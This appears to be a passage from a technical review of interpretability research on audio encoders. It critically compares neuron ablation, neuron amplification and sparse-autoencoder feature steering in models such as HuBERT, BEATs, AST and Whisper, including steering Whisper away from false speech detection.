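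The choice of decoder also affects the count. Suppose one dimension represents a bark as 1 and a siren as −1, and each occurs independently in 5% of inputs. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both unless they coincide, so it explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the sounds are. Linear probes, commonly used on audio encoders, could therefore miss features in superposition. A more flexible decoder may instead compute a property that the encoder doesn't represent. Running the same decoder on an untrained copy of the encoder would show how much it can recover without any learned features.

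Evidence from language models is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues discuss a study in which Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a compound word and to several unrelated phrases. For one compound, summing the activations of three of these neurons separated it almost perfectly from other word combinations. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the model has more features than neurons.

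Researchers could also measure interference directly, which is easier with sound than with text because they can mix any two recordings. In the pentagon example, a bark and a cello together produce a false reading for a siren. For a real encoder, researchers could estimate feature directions from isolated sounds, use the angles between them to predict which false readings each mixture should produce, and check those predictions. Pairs that rarely occur together in the training data would be the best to test, because superposition should give them the most overlap. The experiment would also need comparison pairs whose sound frequencies overlap just as much but whose feature directions are perpendicular, because one sound can hide another acoustically.

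Researchers could also vary a condition that should produce superposition by training the same encoder at several widths on the same data. If the encoder is in superposition, a narrower layer should hold more features per dimension and show more interference. If the features already fit at right angles, moderate changes in width should make little difference. In toy classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, the feature directions became perpendicular once the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. At that width, all 1,000 attempts to fool the classifier with small changes to its input failed. An audio study could measure the angles between feature directions and the success rate of such attacks as the encoder gets wider.

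The published models are not ideal for this test. Comparing the base and large versions of HuBERT would be an easy first step, but they also differ in depth, so a change in interference might have another cause.

Researchers could test for superposition without changing the encoder's architecture by varying how often a sound occurs in the training data. For example, they could train three copies of the encoder with barks in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the clips. If the encoder uses superposition, barks should share dimensions with other sounds when they are rare and move towards a dimension of their own as they become common. However, common sounds also contribute more to the training loss, which could have the same effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to reweight the loss so that barks contribute the same total amount in each copy.

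## Whether sparse features are a better unit than neurons

A label describes the sounds that activate a unit, but doesn't show whether the network uses that unit. To find out, researchers change the unit's activation and measure how the output changes. They can set the activation to zero (ablation), multiply it (amplification) or add a fixed amount to it (steering). If sparse features are a better unit than neurons, changing a few features should affect the intended behavior more, and everything else less, than changing a few neurons. A second SAE trained on the same encoder should also learn the same features, because otherwise they may reflect the SAE more than the encoder.

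Researchers have run such experiments on both neurons and sparse features, but none of the experiments below changes both in the same encoder. We therefore have to judge each kind of unit against its own controls, such as random neurons or a direction computed without an SAE.

### Removing neurons by their labels

*AND* repeated its "water drops" ablation for every ESC-50 class in all three networks, each time switching off the neurons whose open-vocabulary descriptions mentioned that class. It measured how far the network's confidence, taken from its raw output scores, fell for clips of that class and for clips of the other 49. The table gives averages over all 50 classes. The last column shows the same difference after removing 3,000 random neurons instead.

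| Network | Neurons removed | Drop for chosen class | Drop for other classes | Difference | Difference, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 2,808 | 10.73 | 6.83 | 3.90 | 0.04 |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | 2,677 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| BEATs, frozen | 2,906 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Removing random neurons affected all classes about equally, so the descriptions identify neurons with a somewhat specific effect. But these aren't the most important neurons, since removing 3,000 random neurons from the AST lowered the chosen class's score by 13.52, more than removing the labelled ones did.

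The AST has the largest difference, but its scores also move much more than those of BEATs whatever is removed, so ratios give a fairer comparison. The chosen class's score fell 1.6 times as much as the others' in the AST, 3.9 times in fine-tuned BEATs and 1.2 times in frozen BEATs. By both measures, the frozen encoder's neurons are the least specific, which fits the view that masked prediction leaves neurons mixed.

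Wu and colleagues suggest that frozen BEATs withstands pruning because its remaining neurons compensate for the missing ones. The random control doesn't support this as an explanation for the difference from fine-tuned BEATs, since it lowered scores more in the frozen network (by about 0.7) than in the fine-tuned one (about 0.55). The frozen network may instead have few neurons that matter specifically for a single ESC-50 class.

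The effect also depended on the type of label. When Wu and colleagues chose neurons by closed-vocabulary labels instead, the difference was never above 0.16, and in most cases the chosen class lost less than the others. One of these labelling methods had named all 50 of the AST's output neurons correctly, so a perfect score on output neurons does not guarantee that a method can find the hidden neurons that matter for a class.

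In another test, Wu and colleagues removed between 2% and 10% of the AST's units, starting with those whose descriptions contained the most adjectives. This did not consistently hurt accuracy more than removing random units. Removing units described with basic adjectives, such as "loud" and "high-pitched", hurt accuracy more than removing units described with abstract ones, such as "dramatic", but only slightly more than removing random units. Removing only the units that shared one basic adjective had a much smaller effect.

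### Smaller ablations in self-supervised encoders

Kawamura and colleagues removed far fewer neurons from M2D and chose them by how often they were active in each class. In one test, they zeroed the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness (0.06% of the network). A linear classifier on M2D's output became less accurate for both emotions, while its accuracy for the other four changed little. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

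A second test, which ablated the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, is harder to interpret. The classifier had recognised both genres perfectly before the ablation, and Kawamura and colleagues report no drop for either afterwards, but accuracy improved for country and pop. They suggest that the classifier had made mistakes by relying too heavily on these neurons. If so, the neurons affect classification, but the classifier doesn't seem to need them for the two genres they were selected for. GTZAN has only 100 clips per genre, so a handful of clips could account for the improvement.

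The effect of removing neurons is clearer for gender. Lin and colleagues took a version of MelHuBERT fine-tuned to identify speakers and erased the output weights of the neurons specific to one gender. Erasing the male neurons raised the error rate by 22.4 percentage points for men and 2.2 for women. Erasing the female neurons raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men.

Lin and colleagues don't report a random control for this test. The model had also been trained on speaker labels, which the study found made the groupings by gender and pitch much tighter, so the neurons of the original self-supervised model might be less specific.

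Lin and colleagues instead tested which neurons in the self-supervised model are worth keeping. They removed about 80% of the feed-forward neurons but protected those that track speech sounds, gender and pitch, and then continued the original training. The resulting model recognised phones, identified speakers and reconstructed pitch better than one pruned by removing the neurons with the smallest weights. However, the method for finding the protected neurons selects ones that are often among the most active, so a stricter baseline would keep the most active neurons whatever they respond to.

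### Amplifying a few neurons

Huang and colleagues amplified neurons' activations instead of removing the neurons. In each of their three audio-language systems, they selected the 50 or 200 encoder neurons whose peak activation on a clip most exceeded their peak on noise, then multiplied those neurons' activations by 12 or 16. Two hundred neurons are only 0.12% of the encoder's total.

The systems answered the 2,000 multiple-choice questions in VoxParadox, which cover ten properties of speech, such as the speaker's emotion, age and gender. In each clip, the words contradict the voice, as when a man says he is a woman. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after amplification, and for two controls: amplifying the same number of random neurons, and adding one dense steering vector to the output of an encoder layer.

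| System | Before | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Dense steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6 | 29.0 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 21.2 | 30.9 | 24.6 | 18.2 |

The gains of 25.7, 21.4 and 9.7 percentage points depend on which neurons are amplified. Most of the selected neurons in Audio-Flamingo-3 and Qwen2.5-Omni are in the last encoder layer. Choosing neurons only from that layer kept nearly all of the gain in these two models, but amplifying the whole layer did not help. The selected neurons in Kimi-Audio are more spread out across layers, and limiting the search to one layer eliminated the gain.

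The gains are less impressive when compared with guessing. Nine of the ten tasks have four options and one has two, so guessing would give 27.5% accuracy. The systems started below that because they usually chose the option the words implied. A change that merely made them ignore the words would raise their accuracy to about chance, which is roughly where Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio ended up.

Looking only at answers that avoided the option implied by the words helps separate better use of the voice from less reliance on the words. On the nine tasks with four options, a random guess among the other three would be correct 33% of the time. If every answer was one of the listed options, the published averages imply that amplification raised the share of these answers that were correct from 50% to 60% in Audio-Flamingo-3 and from 33% to 52% in Qwen2.5-Omni, but lowered it from 55% to 49% in Kimi-Audio.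 The first two systems therefore seem to use the voice better after amplification, while Kimi-Audio seems mainly to follow the words less. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on emotion also dropped from 83.5% to 18.0%.

The result from Huang and colleagues is still the best evidence that individual neurons in an audio encoder are a useful unit for changing what a system does. It doesn't show that each neuron represents one concept, because they selected neurons by how they responded to real speech in general.

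### Erasing a vowel from sparse features

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues tested whether removing sparse features could erase one vowel and leave the others intact. They again used the recordings of letter names. They removed features from HuBERT's last layer in order of how well each separated "A" from the other vowels, and trained a new classifier on the remaining features after each removal.

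The reported 19–27% of features needed to erase a concept combines two different measurements. With 1,152 features (19%) removed, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it continued to recognise the other vowels well until more than 27% had been removed. This is evidence of some separation between vowels, although erasing one of them took more than a thousand features.

The number also depends on the classifier. When Aparin and colleagues added a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features (3–6%) was enough, fewer than they needed to remove from HuBERT's original activations. They prefer the higher figure because the penalty can prevent a classifier from using information that is still there. But the classifier without the penalty was unstable because there were more features than training recordings, so the true number could be well below 19%.

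Comparing this with the roughly 5% of units that Wu and colleagues removed from the AST would be misleading, because they left the rest of the network unchanged, so it could not adapt. Aparin and colleagues trained a new classifier after every removal, and "A" counted as erased only when the classifier could no longer detect it from the remaining features. Applied to neurons, this stricter test would probably also require removing many more of them.

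Accents were harder to erase than vowels and required removing about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. Aparin and colleagues contrast this with language models, where removing tens of sparse features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation. They attribute the difference to redundancy and to the way speech spreads information over many cues.

### Steering Whisper away from false speech

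Aparin and colleagues tried to make Whisper less likely to treat noise as speech. They took the 100 sparse features that best predicted this error and shifted each by a fixed amount in the direction that made the error less likely. They counted a false detection when Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below 50%.

| Non-speech collection | No steering | Dense steering | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
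| MUSAN | 33% | 20% | 12% |
| FSD50K | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| WHAM | 51% | 32% | 14% |

Steering with sparse features cut false detections by about 70% on average, while Whisper's word error rate on clean English speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength almost eliminated false detections but raised the error rate to 98.4%.

Some of the improvement came without steering. On WHAM, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them lowered the rate from 51% to 36% before Aparin and colleagues changed any feature. They say this effect needs further study.

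The comparison with dense steering is also incomplete. This baseline steered along the difference between the average activation vector for clips with false detections and the average for other non-speech clips. The highest strength tested gave the best result and left the word error rate almost unchanged at 5.3%, so a stronger setting might have reduced false detections further.

### Sparse features against raw activations

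*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues), a larger study from later in 2026, gave dense steering a fairer test. It tuned the strength of both methods on separate training clips and tested them on nearly 27,000 non-speech clips. Its broader definition of an error also included clips that Whisper transcribed with high confidence, so the starting rates are much higher.

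The table shows the share of non-speech clips that passed as speech, along with error rates for English words (LibriSpeech, clean) and Chinese characters (AISHELL-1).

| Model and method | False speech | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, no steering | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Raw activations, last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Raw activations, three layers | 40.6% | 5.0% | 39.7% |
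| Sparse features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Whisper large-v3, no steering | 86.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Raw activations, last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Sparse features, last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 39.3% |

Sparse features clearly did better on non-speech clips. In Whisper small, they also beat raw steering at three layers, which damaged English about as much. In Whisper large-v3, they reduced false speech by far more than raw steering did and damaged English less. These results used only 25 sparse features in the small model and 10 in the large one.

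Steering with sparse features made Whisper small's transcripts of Chinese speech nearly useless. The SAEs had no Chinese speech in their training data, and passing Chinese speech through them raised the error rate even without steering. A dictionary of sparse features is therefore only reliable for the kinds of sound it was trained on. Neurons don't have this limitation, because they are part of the encoder.

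It isn't clear that sparse features won because they are a better unit. Adding fixed amounts to a few sparse features is equivalent to adding one dense vector to the layer's output. If z contains the feature activations and c the fixed amounts, the decoder computes

W_dec(z + c) + b_dec = (W_dec z + b_dec) + W_dec c

The part in brackets is the SAE's usual reconstruction of the activation, and W_dec c is the same vector for every frame. Both methods therefore push every frame in one fixed direction. The raw method uses the difference between two averages as that direction, while the sparse method uses a classifier to pick the features and scales each change to that feature's typical activation.

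A useful control would add W_dec c to Whisper's original activations without passing them through the SAE. If this reduced false speech equally well, the SAE would only have been needed to find the direction. Skipping the SAE might also avoid some of the damage to Chinese. Another control would use the same classifier to select 25 feed-forward neurons and shift them by amounts scaled the same way.

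Neurons might do well in such a test, since those selected by Huang and colleagues also beat a dense steering vector. The advantage in both studies could come from choosing a few relevant units, whether they are neurons or SAE features. However, the two methods aren't directly comparable, because multiplying a neuron's activation has no effect when that activation is zero, whereas the fixed vector changes every frame.

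Classifiers detected the errors about as well from sparse features as from raw activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 with Whisper small's raw activations and 0.74 with its sparse features. For large-v3, the scores were 0.77 and 0.80. Both representations contain similar information, so the large difference in steering must come mostly from how researchers used that information.

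Attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, were also an effective unit. Aparin and colleagues compare their results with Calm-Whisper, a method that identifies the heads in Whisper's decoder responsible for most of the false speech. On the UrbanSound8K collection, switching off those heads reduced false speech in large-v3 from 96.0% to 24.1%. Steering sparse features reduced it to 30.7% at one layer and 19.9% at two. Fine-tuning the heads reduced it to 15.5% and caused almost no additional errors in English.

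### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

A trained encoder's neurons are fixed, but researchers can train many different SAEs on it. Aparin and colleagues tested how much the choice of SAE matters by training two on the same HuBERT activations from different random starting weights. They counted a feature in the first SAE as matched if its active frames and those of some feature in the second had an intersection over union above 0.5. Two features that are each active in 100 frames would need to share at least 67.

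The published table gives counts out of 6,144 features, which correspond to the following percentages.

| Sounds | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Environmental sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Aparin and colleagues report that over 50% of the features remain consistent across seeds. Among the layers in the table, this is true only of layers 10 and 12 for speech and layer 10 for music, and of none for environmental sounds. They report this test for HuBERT but not for Whisper.

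The percentages underestimate stability somewhat because features that never became active count as unmatched. But inactive features can't explain the result for layer 1. There, 1,532 features matched features from a checkpoint saved halfway through the same training run, so at least that many were active on speech. Only 419 matched features in the second SAE, which is at most 27% of the active features.

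The instability matters for some of the most appealing features in *AudioSAE*. The best feature for whispering was in HuBERT's layer 4, where only 29% of features had a match on speech. HuBERT's laughter features were all in the first six layers. A second SAE might still contain features for these sounds, but this would need to be checked. The phoneme results came from layer 12, where about half of the features matched.

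Very few features from one encoder had a match in another. On speech, at most 180 HuBERT features, or 3%, had a match in Whisper at the same layer. Researchers therefore can't transfer a list of labelled features from one encoder to another. The same is presumably true of neurons, whose positions in a layer depend on the random initial weights.

### One concept, several sparse features

In audio, sparse features rarely match concepts one to one, so researchers usually can't change a concept by changing one feature's value. In the music-retrieval study, for instance, several features often contributed to one tag. Erasing a vowel or an accent took hundreds or thousands of features.

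Some of this is duplication. Aparin and colleagues looked for features active in nearly the same frames as another feature in the same SAE. On speech, about 13% of Whisper's features in layer 1 were duplicates, compared with less than 4% in layer 12. On music, the share in layer 1 was 22%. HuBERT had fewer duplicates, with less than 6% of features on speech at every layer in the table.

These counts miss concepts that are split across features. If one feature responds to men's laughter and another to women's, they may never be active in the same frame, yet a researcher would have to remove both to erase laughter. Larger dictionaries can make such splits more likely because they have more directions for the same sounds.

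The number of sparse features that carry the evidence for a label depends on the encoder. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model that links sounds with text, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight features on average. In the speech encoders, it was spread across more features, which were also more polysemantic. A person can inspect eight features, so sparse autoencoders may be more practical for an encoder like CLAP than for a speech encoder like Whisper.

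### When good reconstruction is not enough

Batra and colleagues found that an SAE's accuracy in reproducing the original activations, which researchers often use to judge it, is a poor guide to whether its units are interpretable. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparse features of one layer to predict the output of the next. Some predictions explained up to 99.8% of the variance, yet in the small version of Whisper, none of the connections between layers was monosemantic when judged by class. Across all the transitions they examined, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was only 0.123.

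The choice of labels could explain part of this. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, so it may have features that each cleanly detect a single vowel, and these would fail the test if the classes were broad kinds of sound. Even so, the low correlation means researchers can't use reconstruction quality as a substitute for checking the features.

Batra and colleagues also corrupted the recordings. The overall direction of Whisper's output vectors changed little, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, and Whisper had the largest drop in score. Sparse features could therefore be a useful warning of changes that the overall direction doesn't show. The result also means that labels based on clean recordings may not apply to noisy ones.

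In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data with known features but recovered only 9% of those features. On language model activations, SAEs whose weights were partly random scored close to fully trained ones on common tests. This evidence doesn't come from audio, but if the same is true of audio encoders, a good label or a successful edit would be weak evidence that the SAE has found something the encoder itself represents.

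Several of the audio results lack a comparison with an SAE whose directions are random. Aparin and colleagues compared their highest-ranked features with randomly chosen features from the same SAE, which shows that the ranking is informative but not that training the SAE was necessary. An SAE with random directions would also have 6,144 features, and some of them would separate two vowels or predict Whisper's errors by chance.

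Other studies of language models are more favorable to sparse features, at least for practical uses. Aparin and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for sparse features over ordinary linear probes on several classification tasks. But others have used sparse features successfully to select training data, detect AI-written text and separate signs of gender from professional content in career biographies. These successes show that SAEs can be useful, but not that their features match the model's own.

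The labelling test by Diwan and colleagues is the closest audio equivalent to a random baseline. Trained sparse features passed it about five times as often as random directions did, so training the SAE clearly increased how many directions had a stable, recognisable meaning. But the test measured only the labels, not how changing a feature affected the speech.
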